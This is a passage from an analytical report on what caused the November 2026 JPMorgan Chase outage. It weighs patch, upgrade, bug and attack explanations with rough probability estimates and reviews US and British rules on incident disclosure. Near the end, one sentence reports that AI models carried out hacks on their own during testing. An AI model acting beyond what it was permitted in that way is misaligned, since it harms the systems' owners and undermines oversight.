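Bank of America had the best-documented patching effort of any US bank, yet it said its systems were operating normally on 16 November, which suggests that heavy patching does not by itself explain an outage. Moynihan later blamed patching for some recent banking glitches, so the work did carry a risk, but even a bank installing many patches runs normally most of the time.

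A rough calculation shows how much the extra patching should change a reader's estimate. At Barclays, 2 of 33 incidents in 2023 and 2024 followed changes to security settings. Suppose that incidents of this kind grow in proportion to the amount of security work, while the other 31 stay the same:

| Measure of growth in security work | Increase | Incidents from security work | Share of all incidents |
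|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | None | 2 of 33 | 6% |
| All disclosed vulnerabilities | 2.4 times | About 5 of 36 | 13% |
| Microsoft's fixes, October | 8 times | 16 of 47 | 34% |
| Microsoft's fixes, November | 20 times | 40 of 71 | 56% |

The estimated share ranges from 13% to 56%, depending on which measure best matches JPMorgan Chase's workload, which the bank has not disclosed. The odds would be even only if security work caused about 15 times as many incidents as before. Rushed testing could raise the share by making each change riskier, while extra staff and gradual releases could lower it. The starting figure is also uncertain because it rests on only two incidents at one British bank.

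## Comparing the possible explanations

JPMorgan Chase's account and the briefing report could both be true, because a patch can trigger an outage whose immediate cause is a bug. But this compatibility does not confirm either account. Choosing between a failed patch and the other possible triggers requires evidence that is more likely to appear if one of them is true than if the others are.

The best such evidence is a remark by Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, who on 5 December reportedly blamed the outage on a mistake in a software upgrade. His remark makes it likely that a recent change triggered the outage, but it doesn't show whether that change was a security patch.

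### Dimon's account of an upgrade error

Two days after Dimon spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 published a short account of his remarks, *摩根大通CEO戴蒙警告：匆忙防御AI威胁将致10倍错误* (2026). According to the article, Dimon said that an error in a software upgrade, not a cyberattack, had caused the recent disruption to the bank's customer services, and that he expected more incidents like it. The article doesn't date the disruption, but the outage of 16 November is the only well-known one that fits.

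The bank's November statements had not mentioned any recent change to the failing system. By December, Dimon had had almost three weeks to hear from his engineers, and unlike Senator Warner and Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, he was talking about his own bank. Companies also seldom admit to mistakes they didn't make. However, Dimon had some reason to favour this explanation, because it fitted his wider warning that rushing to defend against AI would cause more errors.

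An upgrade error is compatible with the bank's explanation of a "software bug" if the new version contained a bug or exposed one elsewhere. If staff installed sound software incorrectly, the bank was using "bug" loosely.

The article paraphrases Dimon in Chinese, so his exact words are uncertain. It uses the Chinese word for "upgrade", not the usual word for a software patch. That slightly favours an explanation other than a patch, but English-language coverage mixes the two terms. Betz, reporting Moynihan's explanation for Fox Business, described the same work as "AI cyber upgrades" in one summary and "AI cybersecurity patching" in another.

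### Why "not an attack" does not mean "not a patch"

The bank's denial of an attack is not also a denial that a patch was involved. An outage can involve an attack, a patch, both or neither. It would involve both if, for instance, attackers tampered with a supplier's patch before a bank installed it.

Ruling out an attack makes a patch slightly more likely. Suppose a reader gives an attack a 10% chance, a patch without an attack 45%, and everything else 45%. If the reader then rules out an attack, the other two rise to 50% each.

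Tangermann treated the two questions separately, noting that the patch explanation was consistent with officials' assurances about cyberattacks. Dimon reportedly denied an attack and admitted a failed upgrade in the same remark, which shows that the two answers can differ.

### Five explanations

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how well it fits the public evidence on Chase.

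| Explanation | What it predicts | Facts that fit | Facts that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch introduced the bug | A security change shortly before the outage, with the faulty code inside it | The bank's "software bug"; Dimon's upgrade error; the briefing report | Nobody known to have seen the bank's records has called the change a patch |
| A patch exposed an older bug | A security change shortly before the outage, with the faulty code in another program | The same facts; the bank blamed a bug and did not mention a change in November | The same gap in the evidence |
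| An old bug surfaced without a recent change, and the briefings generalised from other failures | No relevant entry in the bank's log of changes, and another trigger such as heavy traffic | The trouble appeared around midday on a Monday; the reported briefings did not single out Chase | Dimon's upgrade error |
| A routine upgrade failed | A recent change with no security purpose | Dimon's upgrade error; many earlier bank failures followed ordinary changes | Dimon cited the outage while warning about hurried defences against AI |
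| Someone attacked the bank | Signs of an intruder or of hostile traffic | An extortion group claimed to hold cardholder records on the day of the outage | Denials by the bank, Dimon and federal officials; Dimon's upgrade error |

The two explanations that involve a patch are hard to tell apart from outside the bank, and either would mean the briefing report was right that a security fix was to blame. The difference matters more to the bank because the remedies differ. If the patch itself was faulty, it needed better testing, but if it exposed an old bug, the engineers needed to know which other programs depended on the one they were changing. Microsoft gave the second kind of explanation for its own outage four days earlier, although the changes that exposed its bug were routine.

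In November, a strong competing explanation was that an old bug had surfaced on its own. That can now be true only if Dimon was wrong about his own bank or the Chinese article misreported him, and only if the people who briefed Congress applied an explanation from elsewhere to Chase or were not referring to Chase.

It isn't obvious which other failures the executives would have generalised from. Microsoft, as quoted by Gatz, had described its outage as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". The FAA had blamed a router, and IANS noted that the NSA's public statement did not attribute its disruption to AI either. So if the executives were generalising, they were probably drawing on private knowledge or on smaller failures that had not made the news. Moynihan's later remark about "glitches" suggests that there were some smaller failures. An executive who had spent the autumn dealing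 with bad patches could easily have assumed that Chase had the same problem, and might have been right.

The strongest remaining alternative to the patch explanation is a routine upgrade. Banks replace old software, add features and expand capacity whether or not anyone has found a vulnerability, and any of that work can go wrong.

Dimon said large companies were changing their systems ten times as fast as before. Suppose JPMorgan Chase used to make 100 routine changes a week and now makes 1,000, with the whole increase coming from security work. If every change were equally likely to fail, a failed change would have a 90% chance of being security work. But small patches are usually safer than large upgrades. If each security change is a tenth as likely to cause an outage as a routine one, the 900 security changes carry as much risk as 90 routine ones. The chance then falls to 90 out of 190,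 or about 47%.

Tenfold was a round figure for companies in general, so both percentages are estimates. The calculation suggests that a failed upgrade at a bank in November 2026 was much more likely to be security work than it would have been a few years earlier, but it does not justify assuming that any given failed upgrade was security work.

### Four claims about the change

To say that a rushed fix for a flaw found by AI brought down Chase is to make four claims, each harder to support than the last:

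1. A recent change caused the outage.
2. The change was a security patch.
3. The patch fixed a flaw that AI had found.
4. The bank rushed the patch.

Evidence for a recent change does not necessarily support the other claims. Even if each of the four claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

Dimon's remark is the main evidence that a recent change caused the outage. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had also spoken of "maintenance and technical changes", but he was describing several organisations at once.

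The evidence that the change was a security patch is less direct. Dimon mentioned the outage in a warning about companies that were upgrading their systems to meet security threats from AI. The outage would be a poor example if the upgrade had nothing to do with security, although someone worried about the pace of change might cite any upgrade that went wrong. The briefing report and Warner's office both linked patches to the bank outages in general. Together, this evidence makes a security purpose more likely than not, but the bank's change records could show otherwise.

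The link to AI is even weaker for Chase. The bank was using AI models to look for vulnerabilities, so it probably had many such flaws to fix, but no public source identifies a flaw whose fix may have caused the outage, or even confirms that there was one. If there was, a human researcher might have found it. Or a single update might have fixed dozens of flaws, some found by people and some by AI, in which case AI's role would depend on which fix caused the outage.

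A bank can upgrade its security without having discovered a flaw. 中财网 also reported that the NSA and large technology companies were urging businesses to adopt encryption that future quantum computers could not break, at a time when investors feared that AI would speed up attacks on existing encryption. A bank that replaced its encryption to guard against such attacks would be responding to a threat from AI, but it would not be patching a vulnerability that an AI model had found in its software. An outage caused by that change would therefore not fit the briefing report.

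The claim that the bank rushed is the hardest of the four to support. Dimon said that employees had been working intensely for half a year and were very tired, and that the chance of errors would rise tenfold along with the pace of change. He was speaking about companies in general, and tired employees can still complete every test.

"Rushed" is too vague to check. It could mean that engineers skipped a test they normally ran, that they installed a patch during business hours instead of waiting for the weekend, or that managers overruled a warning. Forlini raised other possibilities about the outages in general, including that AI tools had exaggerated how serious some flaws were, or that people had approved large batches of recommended changes without proper vetting. There is no public evidence that any of this happened at JPMorgan Chase.

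### How much the reported briefings should count

A calculation with assumed figures, leaving out Dimon's later remark, shows how much depends on whether the briefings were about Chase. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a recent change caused the outage, and that the reported testimony was three times as likely if a change was the cause as if it was not.

If a change caused 40 of 100 such outages, and the testimony appeared in 60% of those 40 and 20% of the other 60, it would appear in 24 outages caused by a change and 12 with another cause. A change would therefore have caused 24 of the 36 outages with testimony, or about 67%.

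That result assumes the speakers were talking about Chase. If they were describing other companies, they would have said the same things whatever had happened at Chase, so the estimate should stay at 40%. The table shows results between these two cases, assuming that if no change was to blame, testimony about other companies would be as common as testimony about Chase.

| Chance that the testimony was about Chase | How many times likelier the testimony is if a change was to blame | Resulting chance that a change was to blame |
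|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 57% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0% | 1 | 40% |

The middle rows are closest to the position of a careful reader on 18 November, who could not tell which banks the speakers meant.

Dimon's remark avoids this problem because he was describing his own bank. Suppose he was ten times as likely to blame an upgrade if one caused the outage as if something else did. His remark alone would then raise the reader's estimate that an upgrade was the cause from 40% to 87%. It would not raise the chance that a security patch was the cause to 87%, because he could have been describing a routine upgrade.

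### The theory of a flood of hostile traffic

The most detailed public argument for an attack came from Matthew Andriani, whose company, MazeBolt, sells tests of how well organisations withstand distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In a DDoS attack, someone uses many computers to send a service so many requests that genuine customers cannot get through. In *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, Andriani (2026) argued that the failures at Microsoft, the FAA and the banks resembled such attacks because services were unreachable, systems were overloaded and recovery took hours.

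Andriani offered no evidence of hostile traffic at Chase. He also wrote that Chase had not said what its "technical issue" was, although the bank had publicly blamed a software bug nearly a day before his article appeared.

The pattern of failures at Chase counts against a simple flood, which would mainly affect a bank's public website and app. Some customers could log in but could not use every service, and branch counters and cash machines, which normally reach the bank's computers over private connections, also had problems.

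A more sophisticated attack remains possible. Attackers could imitate customers checking their balances, and so overload the internal systems that branches also need. But an ordinary balance check requires a successful log-in, so attackers would have needed working access to a great many accounts or a way around the log-in. An attack could also have triggered a software bug, just as a patch could, so the word "bug" does not by itself rule out an attack.

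The outage's resemblance to an attack is weak evidence of one, because ordinary faults can also overload systems. Andriani's best example was the FAA outage, in which a newly installed router reportedly made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. He called that "the textbook definition" of denial of service, but if the official account is right, the router was malfunctioning and there was no attacker. A fault that slows a bank's systems can also create extra traffic, because customers try again and apps automatically resend their requests.

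Andriani made a stronger argument about early denials, since "no indication" of an attack on the first day does not mean that investigators have ruled one out. He also pointed out that companies have an incentive to describe an attack as a technical problem, because regulators, investors and customers would question them about an attack.

By December the case against an attack was stronger, because Dimon had denied one after his engineers had had time to investigate, and had attributed the outage to an upgrade error. His denial is not independent of the bank's earlier ones, and the federal officials who found no sign of an attack may have relied partly on what the bank told them. But the bank was in the best position to know. If an attack did cause the outage, the bank would have had to miss the evidence for weeks or mislead the public repeatedly, including about the upgrade error.

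Andriani also argued that three failures in five days formed a pattern that deserved investigation. The pattern did deserve investigation, but it does not favour an attack over the alternatives. Unusually heavy patching could also produce several failures close together. So could chance, since large organisations often have outages and journalists look harder for them after the first few.

### A break-in or a link to the stolen data

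There was good reason to consider a break-in, a different kind of attack from a flood of traffic. On 13 November, three days before the outage, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using an AI-powered tool called ARTEX since August to automate attacks. Its designers had built it for penetration testing, or probing a system's defences by attacking them. According to Gatz, some attackers had taken less than three hours to gain privileged access, the extensive control normally reserved for administrators.

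An intruder could damage a payment system directly, or a bank could shut down a service to keep an intruder from going further. In either case, "a software bug" would be at best an incomplete explanation. 中财网 reported that the London-based bank Standard Chartered had briefly suspended mobile banking in some markets after it detected unusual activity. But a deliberate shutdown fits poorly with what customers saw at Chase, where many payments were slow but the bank kept processing others.

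On 19 November, JPMorgan Chase disclosed that marketing data had been stolen from its suppliers. The theft shows that attackers were interested in the bank, but not that they caused the outage. The bank said there was "no connection" between the theft and the outage.

The theft could have led to the outage in two main ways. The attackers might have used a supplier's access to get into the bank's payment systems. Or the bank might have discovered the theft and broken those systems with a hurried security change. The attack would then have led to a failed patch, even if the attackers never reached the payment systems. Taken literally, "no connection" rules out both possibilities, so it is a broader denial than the earlier "not cyber-related".

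The main evidence for a link is that the extortion group n0n published its claim on the day of the outage. But thieves often announce a theft well after taking the data, and the group could have picked that Monday because Chase was already in the news. The time of its post would help test that idea, since a claim posted before noon could not have been a response to the public reports of trouble.

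## Finding the records that could confirm the cause

JPMorgan Chase's records could probably settle what triggered the outage, but no US rule clearly requires anyone to publish them. An official report may therefore never be published, and the lack of one wouldn't be a sign that the bank is hiding something.

### The bank's change log and incident review

Large banks log the changes they make to their systems, and they write an internal review after a serious failure. Someone with access to both records could test each part of the claim that a rushed fix for a flaw found by AI caused the Chase outage.

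| Question | Most useful record | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a recent change cause the outage? | The incident review | The bank |
| Was the change a security patch? | The reason given in the change log | The bank |
| Had AI found the flaw? | The original report of the vulnerability | The bank or its supplier |
| Did the bank rush? | The times of each test and approval | The bank |

The change log alone is not enough to identify the cause. If the bank makes 1,000 changes a week, spread evenly, it made nearly 300 over the weekend before the outage, and almost all of them did no harm. Engineers can test a suspected change by installing it on a spare copy of the system. If the fault appears, and then disappears when they remove the change, that change was the trigger. An incident review should describe any such test.

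A log can also be incomplete, because some suppliers update their products directly. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update went straight to customers' computers, so many customers probably had no entry for it in their own logs.

### Suppliers' notices

If the bug was in another company's product, that company may have published a warning for its other customers, as software suppliers often do when a patch causes trouble. A mid-November warning about a product that banks use for payments would be a rare clue available to outsiders. It would not normally name JPMorgan Chase, so a reader would still need evidence that the bank used the product and had installed the patch.

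Federal rules also require some suppliers to warn banks privately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Computer-Security Incident Notification*, a "bank service provider" must tell affected banks as soon as possible about a serious disruption likely to last four hours or more. The duty doesn't apply to maintenance or software updates that the supplier announced in advance. It covers only services subject to the Bank Service Company Act, so a company that only sold the bank a program to run on the bank's own machines might not have to send a notice.

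### The 36-hour rule

Banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident is serious enough to report, even if the fault began earlier. For Chase's national bank, that regulator is the OCC. If JPMorgan Chase reached that conclusion at 1 p.m. on Monday 16 November, it had until 1 a.m. on Wednesday to notify the OCC.

The rule applies to any "computer-security incident", which it defines as an event that does actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data, whether or not the event is an attack. The bank must report the event if it materially disrupts services to a material portion of its customers, or is reasonably likely to.

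The regulators considered failures without an attacker when they wrote the rule. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) records that two commenters wanted to exclude non-malicious causes. The regulators replied that the definition includes incidents "from whatever cause". They also rejected another commenter's objection that a failed upgrade was not technically a security incident. Their list of reportable incidents includes "a failed system upgrade or change that results in widespread user outages". They rejected a suggested exemption for outages shorter than 48 hours, which would have covered the one at Chase.

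The rule almost certainly still applied in November 2026. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), published in June, lists it among current requirements. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still included the part containing the rule on 4 June (*Authority, purpose, and scope*). The OCC proposed changes to its confidentiality rules in August, but those are in a different part of the code.

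JPMorgan Chase therefore probably had to notify the OCC, whether the trigger was a security patch, a routine upgrade or an old bug. If it turns out that the bank reported a "computer-security incident", that would not contradict its statement that the outage was "not cyber-related" or be evidence of an attack.

The notice might not contain much about the trigger either. The regulators wanted an early alert, so they required banks to report only that an incident had occurred, which a bank can do by telephone. Regulators also contacted lenders directly about the disruption, so the formal notice may have given them little new information.

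### Why regulators keep their files closed

The regulators' confidentiality rules cover the notices, as well as examination reports and letters between a bank and its examiners. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) explains that supervision depends on a candid exchange of information. A bank that expected its admissions to be published would probably admit less, and examiners would take longer to find problems.

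The restrictions also apply to the bank. Under the rules in force in August 2026, it generally needed the OCC's permission to disclose the regulator's nonpublic information. This could prevent the bank from publishing a letter in which examiners had criticised its patching, but it does not seem to stop a bank from describing its own software fault, as Dimon did in December.

On 3 August, the OCC proposed loosening these rules. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) lists six situations in which a bank could share such information without asking first, including with service providers, prospective senior executives and possible merger partners, but publication is not among them. The proposal would also let people request certain records once the records are 25 years old, which for a letter written in November 2026 would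 be November 2051.

Regulators may not hold copies of the most revealing documents. In July, they agreed on special handling for "highly sensitive" material in bank examinations. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and technical details of specific weaknesses as examples. Examiners can read such documents at the bank, or use summaries, instead of storing them on government systems. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026), the regulators had reason to be cautious, because the OCC had told Congress more than a year earlier that someone had gained unauthorised access to highly sensitive information in a cyber incident.

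The OCC does publish its formal enforcement actions, such as fines and orders to stop an unsafe practice. An order that criticised how JPMorgan Chase tested its patches would be useful evidence, though it might cover years of weaknesses without mentioning 16 November. Examiners can also deal with a problem privately, so they may have found one even if the OCC publishes no order.

### The SEC's rule for investors

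The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, separately requires them to disclose material cybersecurity incidents publicly, usually within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. "Material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor.

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises a company's systems or the information in them. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it explained that an accident could qualify, such as a company exposing customers' data by mistake. A bug like the one at Lloyds, which could show customers other people's transactions, might therefore count.

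A bug that only delayed payments fits the SEC's definition much less naturally, especially if the bank had approved the change that triggered it. Even if the definition did cover the Chase outage, a disruption of about eight hours with no reported loss of deposits was probably not material to a firm with $4.4 trillion in assets. The lack of an SEC report is therefore very weak evidence about the cause.

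According to LexBlog, which carries legal commentary, trade associations asked the SEC to abolish the requirement because early reports were often incomplete and led to lawsuits. Failing that, they wanted a narrower definition of an incident, in line with the bank regulators' definition. That definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires actual harm, but it also covers failures from any cause. If the SEC copied it word for word, a failed patch would fit it more easily than it fits the current one, though the company would still have to report the failure only if it was material.

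### What officials and lawmakers did next

Regulators asked lenders whether the outage was contained and whether it was an attack, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters. One of them said the Treasury had also made inquiries. Neither mentioned a request for JPMorgan's change log, but the OCC could ask for it later because it assesses every bank's technology in each examination cycle of 12 to 18 months.

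On the day of the outage, Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, urged banks to "promptly inform the public about what went wrong." In the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to Reports of Technical Disruptions* (2026), she also wanted to know which services had failed and when they would return, and called for regulators to make sure that harmed customers were compensated. She made the statement a day before the briefing report and did not ask about patches.

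Other lawmakers concentrated on AI and security in general:

- On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to ask for a national effort against cyber threats that use AI. Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, quote their warning that installing patches could take weeks or months, "potentially disrupting essential services". That is a general point about patching, not a finding about Chase.
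- By 18 November, members of both parties had proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Stanciuc mentioned a new House bill the same day, in connection with the speed at which AI finds bugs, and may have meant this one.
- On 2 December, House Democrats signalled plans to investigate AI companies and propose new rules. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that they were responding to AI models that had carried out hacks on their own during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

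The review board is the proposal most likely to produce public explanations of future outages. It would help with a case like Chase's only if it could investigate failures that involved no attacker and obtain a company's internal records. Senator Warner's proposed disclosure law might reveal more about vulnerabilities found by AI, but a list of vulnerabilities would not show which patch, if any, had stopped a bank's payments.

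Coverage up to early December includes no published letter from a congressional committee to JPMorgan Chase about the outage, and no reply from the bank. That could change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of the House. Waters would then probably lead the committee, which can demand documents by subpoena. On 13 November, three days before the outage, she called for officials to preserve federal records before the change of control, but that demand would not cover the bank's own log.

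### What Britain published

The British House of Commons Treasury Committee obtained much of this kind of information in 2025. After the Barclays outage that January, it wrote to nine large banks and building societies about their failures over the previous two years and published their replies. The 158 failures lasted at least 803 hours in total, or about five hours each on average. At about eight hours, the Chase outage would have been longer than that average, but not extraordinary.

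The banks briefly stated the cause of each failure. A similar entry for Chase, which might read "Failed security update to an internal payment system, about eight hours," would answer the main question in the dispute.

The British replies were also limited, since Barclays never explained what triggered its January outage. A US committee would need to ask specifically whether anyone had changed the failing system, why, and whether undoing the change restored service.

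### How much the bank could safely publish

Publishing the full records would be dangerous because attackers could learn from a change log which products the bank uses, how quickly it patches them and which patches it has removed.

But the public could judge the cause from partial records. The bank could leave out the product's name and wait to publish until engineers had replaced any failed update with a working one. Cloudflare went further in December 2025, publishing a detailed account of its outage the same day. Disclosure was easier for Cloudflare because the vulnerability that prompted its security work was already public.

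Other banks about to install the same patch may urgently need the product's name. They can get it privately from the supplier, from regulators or through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry group that the OCC coordinates with.

A stronger objection to routinely publishing incident reviews is that engineers who expect outsiders to read them may leave out embarrassing details that would help prevent another failure. A short public summary, separate from the internal review, would reduce that problem. But the bank would still control the wording, so the summary would be more convincing if the OCC or a congressional committee had checked it against the change log.
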